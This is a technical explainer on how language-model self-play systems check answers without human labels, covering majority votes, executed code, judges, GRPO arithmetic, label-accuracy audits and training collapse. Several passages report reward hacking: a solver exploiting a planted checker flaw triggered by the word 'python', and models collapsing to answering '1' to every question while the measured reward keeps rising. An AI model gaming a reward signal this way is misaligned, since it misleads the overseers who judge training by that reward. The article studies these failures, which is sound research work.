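# How self-play systems check answers without human labels: majority votes, executed code, documents and reward models

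## How a self-play loop decides that an answer is correct

In self-play, a machine learning system trains on games or tasks it creates itself. The method became famous through board games such as chess and Go, which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The rules of the game determined who won. Researchers have since applied self-play to language models. One role, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, answers them. The model learns from the results without human-written tasks or answers.

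The rules of a board game determine who won, but a newly invented maths problem comes without an answer key. Training therefore needs a correctness signal, which is some other procedure for judging answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), which applied self-play to writing Rust programs with machine-checked guarantees, describes obtaining a reliable reward signal as a central obstacle for self-play.

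Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of about 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained in 2025 and 2026. These models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and they are not very varied. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty correctness checks. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

### One turn of the loop

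Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, set out the loop for a task in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print. With an invented example filled in, one turn goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input. Suppose the program adds up the squares of a number's digits, and the input is 2026.
2. The Python interpreter runs the program and prints 44. That output becomes the answer key.
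3. An admission filter decides whether the task enters the training pool. Pu and colleagues ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs finished and printed the same thing.
4. The solver attempts the task several times. Each attempt is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that the correctness signal accepts is the task's pass rate.
5. The solver earns a reward for each accepted rollout, the proposer earns a reward that depends on the pass rate, and the training algorithm updates the model on both.

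Proposer and solver are usually one network under two different prompts, so an update to either role changes both.

The proposer's reward varies between systems. Pu and colleagues set it to 1 minus the pass rate, which favours hard tasks. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare several other designs, including one that gives the highest reward when the pass rate is one half. In their own system, they also use the pass rate to select tasks, and train the solver only on those with a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7.

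### How a reward changes the model

The method for updating the model is older than this kind of language-model self-play, and it was built around human answer keys. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Earlier practice scored answers with a reward model, a network that learns from preference data to rate text. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple check that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably right and nothing otherwise.

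The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which compared maths answers with known solutions and ran code against prepared tests. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Self-play uses the same training method but replaces the known solutions and prepared tests with other ways of checking answers.

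The usual update rule is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

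Suppose the solver tries the digit problem eight times. Three rollouts end in 44 and earn 1, and five end in assorted other numbers and earn 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The update then makes the text of the accepted rollouts more likely and the text of the rejected ones less likely. (The full formula also caps the size of a single update and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.)

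If the signal accepts all eight rollouts, or none, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task, which is why many systems reward the proposer for tasks of medium difficulty. If the signal accepts just one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, twice that of the earlier example, so a single mistaken acceptance on a hard task can have a large effect on training. In the standard setup, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so when bad reasoning ends in a lucky guess, training reinforces the reasoning as much as the answer.

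Truth appears nowhere in the formula. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, mistakes included.

### Four substitutes for a human answer key

The substitutes in use are these:

- A vote. The solver answers many times and its most common answer becomes the key, as in R-Zero.
- Execution. A program runs and its output, or the result of a test or proof check, settles the matter, as in Absolute Zero.
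- A document. The proposer takes a question and its answer from an existing text, as in SPICE.
- A judge or reward model. A model reads the answer and gives a verdict or a score, as in self-rewarding models, which grade their own responses.

An answer key that a model produces, and that may therefore be wrong, is a pseudo-label. The vote always yields one.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) sorts the signals used to judge answers without human labels by source. Internal signals come from the model alone, either from agreement among its answers or from the probability it gives to its own words. External signals come from something outside the model, such as a compiler or a body of text.

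Suppose the solver now tends to drop one of the digits, so that three of its eight rollouts give 40, two give 44, and the other three give three different wrong numbers. The vote makes 40 the answer key, even though the interpreter still prints 44. Under a vote, the pass rate is the agreement share, the fraction of rollouts that give the most common answer, so it measures how consistently the solver answers, whether or not it is right.

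Judges are hard to place in this scheme. He and colleagues count self-verification as external because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat judges that train themselves as a borderline case. The argument that checking is easier is convincing when the check is a computation, such as testing a proposed integral at a few points, but weaker when a model reads the answer and gives an opinion. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that judges tend to work out their own solution and compare. On hard problems, when a judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. A judge that shares the solver's weights is likely to share some of its errors, so its verdict is more like a majority vote than the result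 of running code.

An external signal can be wrong too. The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

### Reported accuracy and true accuracy

Two numbers describe how a correctness signal errs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These are shares of different groups, so they need not add up to any particular total.

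Take 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. A lenient signal accepts all 50 correct answers and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. It reports 90% correct when the truth is 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation, which in words is:

reported accuracy = true-positive rate × true accuracy + false-positive rate × (1 − true accuracy)

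Zhou and colleagues measured a false-positive rate even higher than the 80% in that example. Their judge, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by the weaker model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger model made its mistakes within coherent arguments, whereas the weaker model's arguments contradicted themselves. If a judge accepts every correct answer and 83% of the wrong ones, it will report that 90% are correct when the true figure is about 41%. The study compared two finished models rather than following one through training, but it suggests that a judge with fixed abilities may in effect become more lenient as the solver improves.

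A judge's errors can also make the reported accuracy too low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It reports 42% accuracy when the truth is 20%, and 90% when every answer is correct. A reported 90% is therefore hard to interpret without estimates of the two rates. With those estimates, one can calculate the true accuracy, but making them requires answers that people have graded. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 graded answers are enough to estimate the true accuracy to within an interval ten percentage points wide.

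Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a checker that errs at random. They found that the direction of learning depends on the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, known as Youden's index. When the index is above zero, correct answers earn higher advantages on average and the solver improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. At zero, the reward carries no information. Below zero, training drives the solver towards wrong answers. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the direction of learning switched at zero, as predicted.

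By that measure, even a checker that makes many errors looks usable. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives an index of about 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, but its index was still well above zero, at about 0.50.

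This is only slightly reassuring, for two reasons. First, an average over many tasks hides the tasks on which the index is negative. In the altered digit problem, the vote rejects both correct rollouts and accepts three of the six wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is 0 and its false-positive rate is 0.5, so the index is −0.5, and training on that task makes the wrong answer, 40, more likely. The damage is smaller when wrong answers are scattered, because few of them match the wrong majority answer and the rest correctly receive no reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote experiment in which only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were.

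The other reason is the assumption that the checker's errors are random. A solver cannot learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to produce a feature that fools the checker every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which researchers planted such a flaw. The word "python" could make the checker accept a wrong answer. First-attempt accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no planted flaw. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Such a flaw can have a low false-positive rate at the start of training, when the solver rarely writes the trigger.

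### Where a wrong verdict enters training

Errors in checking answers most obviously affect the solver's reward. A wrong answer marked correct gets the same +1.29 as a right one, and when a right answer is marked wrong, training makes the solver less likely to give it.

The error in the proposer's reward is harder to see, because a task with a wrong answer key looks just like a hard task. Suppose the key is 40 and the solver correctly answers 44 all eight times. The pass rate is zero, so a proposer rewarded with 1 minus the pass rate gets the maximum. Absolute Zero handles this case by withholding the reward when the pass rate is exactly zero. But if the solver mistakenly answers 40 just once, the pass rate rises to one eighth and the proposer gets 0.875 for a broken task. If the reward instead peaks at a pass rate of one half, an ambiguous question gets the full reward when the solver's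 answers split evenly between two readings.

A judge's errors also affect the filter that admits tasks for training. If a judge accepts half of all wrong answers, a task that the solver never gets right will have a measured pass rate of about 0.5, in the middle of the band that Yu and colleagues keep for training. The task then enters the pool as if it were ideal practice material, and every reward the solver earns on it is for a wrong answer.

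A filter can also fail by not checking whether a task has a definite answer. Some Python programs print different things on different runs, for instance when the output depends on the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set. When Pu and colleagues removed their filter, many such programs entered the training pool, and the solver's accuracy on the coding task fell almost to zero, even in runs where the interpreter supplied the answers used to reward the solver.

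### What "no human labels" leaves out

"Without human labels" means that nobody writes an answer for each new task, but the system may still depend on people in other ways. Yang and colleagues rank training methods by how much continuing human work they need, and state that even the most autonomous methods can rely on objectives, data, tools and environments that humans made.

Most of the human contribution enters the model before self-play begins. People wrote most of its training text, and when a majority vote picks the right answer, it is because training on that text had already made the model favour that answer. People also wrote the Python interpreter, the documents from which SPICE draws its answers, and the prompts that describe a good task to the proposer.

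Reward models often learn from human preferences, but they can learn them indirectly, through another model's judgments. To train the model that scored helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had another language model choose the better response in each pair. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them.

Some systems still use a few human labels. Yu and colleagues mix in 1% or 5% of a 232,000-item question set, roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples, to keep the proposer from drifting.

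Researchers also use human answers to check whether self-play training worked. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own majority votes and compared its rewards with the true answers during training. The measured reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell, so the reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress. A lasting fall in accuracy of this kind is called a collapse.

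## Majority voting as the answer key

In majority voting, a short script extracts the final answer from each of the solver's rollouts, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The winner only needs more votes than any other answer, so a "majority" may be three votes out of ten. Ties need a separate rule. In *SeRL*, a self-play system for maths problems, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose the shortest of the tied answers. They also point out that the method does not suit creative writing, which has no single final answer, or proofs, where the reasoning itself matters.

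### From decoding to training

Voting started as a way to improve the answers of a trained model. In 2022, researchers at Google introduced self-consistency decoding, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the final answer that most of them reach. The method does not change the model, so a wrong vote affects only one reply.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, trains the model by rewarding rollouts that match the majority vote. The questions come from an existing set, typically the test the model will later take, with the answers withheld. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result on MATH-500 in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate than the original 64-sample vote.

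TTRL still needs someone to supply the questions. SeRL needs only 500 human-written problems, which the model uses as examples for writing more. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) needs no starting problems.

### How R-Zero labels its questions

R-Zero makes two copies of one base model and trains one as the proposer and the other as the solver, in alternating phases. The proposer trains first, with a reward that favours questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree. Labelling then goes as follows:

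1. The proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions.
2. The solver answers each question 10 times.
3. The most common of the 10 answers becomes the label.
4. The admission filter keeps a question only if 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 of the 10 answers match the label.
5. The solver trains on the remaining questions with GRPO. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.

The label stays fixed throughout the solver's training phase. TTRL instead takes a new majority vote over each group of rollouts, so a question's label can change each time training returns to it.

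### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority answer is then right about 75% of the time with 11 votes and about 98% of the time with 101. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem also shows that adding votes makes the majority less reliable when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 votes and about 2% of the time with 101.

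Extra votes therefore help on some questions and hurt on others. If a set is split evenly between the 60% kind and the 40% kind, 11 votes and 101 votes both label half of it correctly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general result for questions with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that the sampled vote differs from the answer the model is most likely to give. Then:

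- if the model's most likely answer is right, the chance of a wrong label is V;
- if the model's most likely answer is wrong, the chance of a wrong label is 1 − V.

They prove that V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of votes and ρ is the chance that a single vote is right. V thus shrinks exponentially as votes are added, and the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. More sampling cannot reduce that second share and generally cannot reveal it, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

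Most maths questions have far more than two possible answers, which makes majority voting much more reliable when wrong votes rarely coincide. If 11 votes again each have a 40% chance of being right, but the wrong votes are spread evenly over twelve alternatives with a 5% chance each, the right answer wins outright about 83% of the time, compared with 25% when all the wrong votes go to one rival. Multiple-choice questions lose much of this advantage because they offer only a few wrong answers.

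The calculation no longer holds when rollouts make the same mistake. Rollouts from one model are sampled independently, but they all come from the same weights, so one misunderstanding can appear in most of them. For example, a solver might tend to read "the sum of the squares of the digits" as "the square of the sum of the digits", which for 2026 gives 100 instead of 44. If seven in ten rollouts make this mistake, adding more votes makes 100 more likely to become the label. Sampling one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten different people, some of whom would probably read the question correctly.

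This is also why a benchmark score is a poor guide to the quality of the labels. A solver that averages 60% might be right 60% of the time on every question, in which case voting would correct nearly all its errors. But it might instead be almost always right on 60% of the questions and almost always wrong on the rest, and then voting would correct almost none of them.

### How often R-Zero's labels are right

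Huang and colleagues checked their labels twice. For the first audit, they sampled 200 questions from each of the first three stages of training from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. For the second, they used a Gemini model from Google as the reference and mention a sample of 500 questions. This audit covered a fourth stage and a variant in which one network plays both roles. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the reference.

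| Training steps | GPT-4o as reference | Gemini as reference | One network in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
| 30 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 46.6 |
| 45 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 32.6 |
| 60 | not measured | 42.2 | 33.8 |

Voting made the labels more accurate. In the first audit, the best solver, answering each first-stage question once, matched GPT-4o on 61% of them, 18 points below the vote. By the third stage the vote's lead had shrunk to 12.5 points. Harder questions explain much of the fall in label accuracy. The first-stage solver, left unchanged, scored 59% on the first set of questions and 47% on the third.

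In the second audit, larger solvers did not produce more accurate labels. Labels from models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were all about 70% correct after 15 steps and between 42% and 45% correct after 60. This is probably because each proposer adjusts its questions to its own solver, so a stronger solver gets harder questions.

The two audits disagree by 8 points at the first stage and by 13 to 14 points at the next two, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the gap. Chance could account for some of it, since a sample of 200 leaves a margin of about six points either way, but probably not for the larger gaps. The choice of reference may matter more. Huang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o was a perfect annotator, but it makes mistakes, which can push the measured accuracy up or down. Suppose the labels are right on 60 questions out of 100 and the reference on 85, their mistakes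 are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on only 51 questions, so the audit will report an accuracy of 51% instead of 60%. If the reference tends to make the same mistakes as the solver, the audit will count those mistakes as correct labels and can overstate the accuracy.

A reference model probably also makes more mistakes as the questions get harder, so its errors may account for some of the measured decline. Ambiguous questions are a further problem because they have no single right answer. The downward trend is more trustworthy than any single figure because it appears with both references and at all three model sizes.

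The variant with one network matters because many self-play systems are built that way. Its labels were worse at every stage, and by 45 steps only about a third of them matched the reference. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers. This hypothesis is plausible because a misconception that shapes a question may well shape the answer too.

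Systems that work with images show a similar decline. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated label accuracy of VisPlay fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), another image-based system, also takes 10 votes per question and keeps questions with an agreement share between 0.3 and 0.8. Voting always produces a label, even for a question that makes no sense, and when RISE was trained without an extra model-based check on questions and labels, the share of questions that were both valid and correct eventually fell below 10%.

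### Votes compared with computed answers

Auditing majority votes against computed answers avoids relying on a reference that may itself be wrong. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about short synthetic videos, such as a shell game in which the viewer must follow a hidden object. A program generates each video and records every event in it, so the correct option is known exactly and serves as the training answer. For 7,420 groups of eight rollouts from the solver, Zhu and colleagues also worked out which option a majority vote would have chosen.

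| Outcome of the vote, in % of groups | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| Wrong label, though at least one rollout was right | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Wrong label, with all eight rollouts in agreement | 21.3 | 8.3 |
| Tie, so no label | 7.2 | 10.4 |

The first row includes the second and third. With ties also excluded, the vote gave the right option in only about 36% of groups for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one.

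These figures are worse than R-Zero's, at least partly because of the setting. The task was hard for these models. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model answered only 25.9% of a separate set of test questions correctly. The multiple-choice format also concentrates wrong votes on a few options. The result should not be applied directly to open-ended maths, but it shows how inaccurate majority voting can be when a weak solver has only a few wrong answers to choose from.

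The unanimous errors are the most troubling because they can't be detected from the votes. For the smaller model, all eight rollouts agreed on the same wrong option in about one group in five. A filter that required high agreement would keep every one of these labels. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own system, DiagEvo. Its filter requires both a suitable agreement share and a clear lead over the second most common answer, but an error that most rollouts share can meet both conditions.

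The larger model made far fewer unanimous errors but more often had a correct rollout that was outvoted. In those cases, the error is at least accompanied by disagreement among the rollouts.

### What the size of the majority reveals

Agreement is still informative on average. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a model derived from Meta's Llama, on DAPO-MATH, a set of maths problems with known answers. It sampled 64 answers to each problem from each model and plotted how often the most common answer was right against the number of votes it received. For both models, larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy dropped sharply when the majority was small. At least one of the 64 answers was right much more often than the most common answer was, so the models often produced the right answer but gave a wrong one more frequently.

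The pattern is similar when the votes are verdicts on an answer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model judged solutions repeatedly, its majority verdict became more accurate as the required share of votes rose.

R-Zero's filter works against this pattern at the upper end. It discards questions on which 8, 9 or 10 answers agree, which are the ones whose labels are most likely to be right. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one:

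- on 600 questions, the solver is right 95% of the time;
- on 200, it is right 60% of the time;
- on 200, it is right 40% of the time.

If the solver votes 10 times on each question and breaks ties at random, about 80% of the 1,000 labels are right. The filter then removes nearly all of the 600 easy questions and keeps most of the others. About 335 questions remain, and only 51% of their labels are right. Label accuracy drops even though the solver hasn't changed, because the filter removed most of the questions on which its vote was reliable.

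Discarding them still makes sense, because the solver learns nothing from a question on which its rollouts all agree. Huang and colleagues justify their preference for middling agreement with a theoretical result in which the potential for learning grows with p(1 − p), where p is the share of rewarded answers. This is largest when p is one half. But in that result p is the solver's success rate, whereas under a vote it is only the agreement share. A question on which the solver splits evenly between a right answer and a wrong one therefore looks ideal by this measure, even though its label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

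The lower limit of the filter, by contrast, should improve the labels, because it removes questions where only one or two answers in ten match the label. The solver has barely any preference among answers to these questions, which may be ambiguous or impossible. The upper limit also helps in one way, since it removes unanimous errors along with the easy questions.

Huang and colleagues tested the filter by training without it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 on maths benchmarks and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning benchmarks. So the filter helped overall, even though it favours doubtful labels. Because the experiment removed both limits at once, it doesn't show which one helped. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the removal of ambiguous and badly posed questions, which would suggest that the lower limit helped. In SeRL, whose filter also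 sets a lower and an upper limit on agreement, removing both led to collapse, with accuracy on MATH-500 at 11.6% instead of 52.6%.

### How much a wrong label costs

The share of wrong labels does not fully measure the damage they do, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly receives no reward. He and colleagues therefore track the accuracy of individual rewards as well as that of labels. R-Zero's filter removes much of the protection that these mismatches provide. It keeps only questions where 3 to 7 of the 10 answers matched the label, so if the label is wrong, roughly 30% to 70% of the rollouts will be rewarded for a wrong answer.

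Wilson and colleagues found that training on many questions at once provides a second kind of protection against wrong majority answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 maths problems and compared the update from the votes with the one the true answers would have produced from the same rollouts. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but by a first-order estimate, the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

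Majority voting works as an answer key only if its errors push the training update in different directions. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the true verdicts at random, the update kept its direction. It did not keep its direction when they flipped the same fraction by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. In all five models they examined, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the majority vote's errors behaved like the random flips.

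That result helps explain how training on votes can sometimes match training on true answers. When Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the standard MATH training problems, it scored 75.4% on MATH-500 with votes and 74.8% with true answers. In other experiments, true answers worked better. Yu, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-MATH, and it scored 76.3% on MATH-500 with TTRL's votes and 85.0% with true answers. The model trained on true answers also scored higher in Wilson and colleagues' own experiment.

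All of these experiments used problems that people had written or collected. Majority voting may be less reliable in self-play, because a proposer that finds one kind of confusing question has an incentive to write many more like it, and the solver's votes could then agree on wrong answers. Votes can also converge on wrong answers as the solver changes during training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on its own votes ended up answering 1 to almost every question, although 1 was correct only about 2.4% of the time.

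## What happens when a model trains on its own majority votes

When a model trains on its own majority votes, each vote changes the model that casts the next one. Suppose that 40% of the solver's rollouts on the digit problem give 100, the misreading, while 30% give the correct 44 and the rest give various other numbers. One round goes like this:

1. The solver samples a group of rollouts, and 100 wins the vote.
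2. Rollouts that end in 100 earn 1. All others earn 0, including the correct ones.
3. The update makes the reasoning that led to 100 more likely.
4. In the next round, 100 starts with a larger share and is even more likely to win.

If 44 had started ahead, the same loop would have strengthened the correct answer.

### The arithmetic of one update

He and colleagues calculate how strong this effect can be. They start from a standard training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. If the reward r stays fixed, the best possible new model has a simple form:

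new probability of a rollout ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A majority vote gives a reward of 1 or 0. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every rollout that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales everything so that the total is 1. If p is the combined probability of the majority rollouts, then:

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The rescaling affects p and 1 − p equally, so it cancels out of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

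new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. It raises the odds of an answer with a 40% share from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a share of 64%. If the improved model becomes the new reference and the calculation is repeated, the share rises to 83% and then 93%. In the digit problem, the correct answer's share falls from 30% to 18%, 8% and 3% over the same three rounds. The majority answer's share would grow by the same amounts if that answer were correct.

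He and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind bring the majority answer's share ever closer to 100%. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which is plausible when the number of rollouts is large, and that every update makes real progress towards the optimum. Actual training takes only one gradient step per vote, so it moves only part of the way towards the optimum. If a step covered a tenth of the distance, the majority answer's share would rise from 40% to about 42% instead of 64%.

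The compounding also depends on measuring the KL divergence from the latest model. With the original model as a permanent reference and β = 1, the optimum would stay at 64%. In practice the KL penalty is weak or absent. He et al. used none in their default runs, and adding one with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that weight the multiplier is e^200, so the majority answer could take almost the whole share even with a permanent reference. The figures for β = 1 illustrate the direction of training but aren't estimates of its speed.

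To check the theorem, He et al. trained on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10, 91.1% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. The share passed 98% on all four problems, and the majority answer never changed.

### Why accuracy rises at first

Training a model on its own majority votes makes it more likely to give the answers it already gave most often, which researchers call sharpening. This can raise accuracy a good deal. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, and that is its most common answer, training can make it answer that problem correctly almost every time.

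Most of the gain seems to come from problems the model could already solve. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while TTRL trained three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and still solved them after training. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, and their accuracy dropped on 21.6%.

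A model's average score can rise even when its accuracy falls on many individual problems. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 even though its accuracy dropped on 53.8% of the problems. Qwen3-4B, which started with far more correct majority votes, lost accuracy on only 0.8% of the problems.

He and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately. The reward was the model's confidence in its own text instead of a vote. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference.

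But some results go beyond sharpening. He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, where the rollout with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each run still corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. They also applied TTRL to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on single attempts to 68.1%. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts had scored only 50.8%. If the same answers had kept winning the vote, the trained model could not have beaten that score, so the majority must have switched from wrong to right on about five problems.

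This is probably because the model uses the same weights for every problem. An update that makes it work more carefully on one problem, or write its final answer in the expected format, can help on others. The theorem covers only a single problem, so it doesn't include this effect.

### Why accuracy later falls

Shared weights also help explain the later decline. Sharpening alone should raise accuracy to the level of the original vote and keep it there, because the model settles on the answer that already had the most votes for each problem. But longer runs end up well below that level.

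He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO-MATH problems and saw it collapse, with the voting reward rising as accuracy fell. On three sets of competition problems, the model had at first matched or beaten one trained on true answers. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the size of each update batch and the KL penalty. In one setting, which split a single rollout group into very small update batches, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Even when they combined the most stable choices, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

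An earlier study, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, using 32 rollouts per problem. On two easier sets, MATH and old AIME problems, the model did about as well as when trained on true answers. On DAPO-MATH it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached with true answers, and then got worse. As performance fell, the voting reward and the distance from the original model both jumped suddenly. By 1,200 steps the model was writing incoherent text followed by the final answer 1, whatever the question.

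If every rollout ends in 1, then 1 wins every vote and every rollout earns the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal solution to the training objective. It also breaks the theorem's first assumption, since 1 was not the original majority answer to most of those questions. The collapsed model has replaced its original majority answers with a single answer, whereas sharpening would have made each of them more likely.

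This was not confined to small models. Qwen3-14B-Base, at the top of the size range in most of this research, also collapsed on DAPO-MATH.

### The effect of the training set

The number of different problems strongly affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training collapsed on sets of 512 or more, but not on sets of 32 or 128. The difference between 32 and 512 held in all three repetitions with different random seeds.

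Repetition therefore cannot be the main cause, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only once or twice in the largest. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon settles on an answer to each problem in a small set, after which all its rollouts agree and the updates stop. In a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems it hasn't settled on an answer to, and it can raise its reward by learning a habit that produces agreement on all of them. They add that training on the small set moved the model less from its starting point. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

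They also tried an extreme case, with 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority was wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels was right, yet accuracy on two separate competition sets had improved, so the gain cannot have come from learning those answers. This result makes small-scale training look fairly safe, which is useful for TTRL, where the model trains on a short test. But it doesn't cover self-play, which is meant to supply an endless stream of new problems.

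The difficulty of the problems also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO-MATH, it did not collapse during three passes through the data, and its accuracy roughly matched that of training on the full set with true answers. They could pick these problems without labels by choosing those with the largest initial majorities. The voting reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little more to gain from agreeing with its own majority.

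The evidence on the number of rollouts conflicts. He and colleagues found that training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with 8 or fewer. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that extra rollouts delayed collapse. They used a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and the easier MATH problems, but neither study shows whether these differences explain the conflicting results. Both found that changing the number of rollouts did not remove the problem.

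### Rewards for confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident in its own words. Every such reward pushes the model towards its existing preferences, but He and colleagues found that the details of the formula determine how training goes wrong:

- **Probability of the whole response.** This reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.90 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.37. The model learned to give overly brief answers.
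- **Average certainty per token.** Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, take an average over the response. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can raise the average by padding its response with repetition, and it did.
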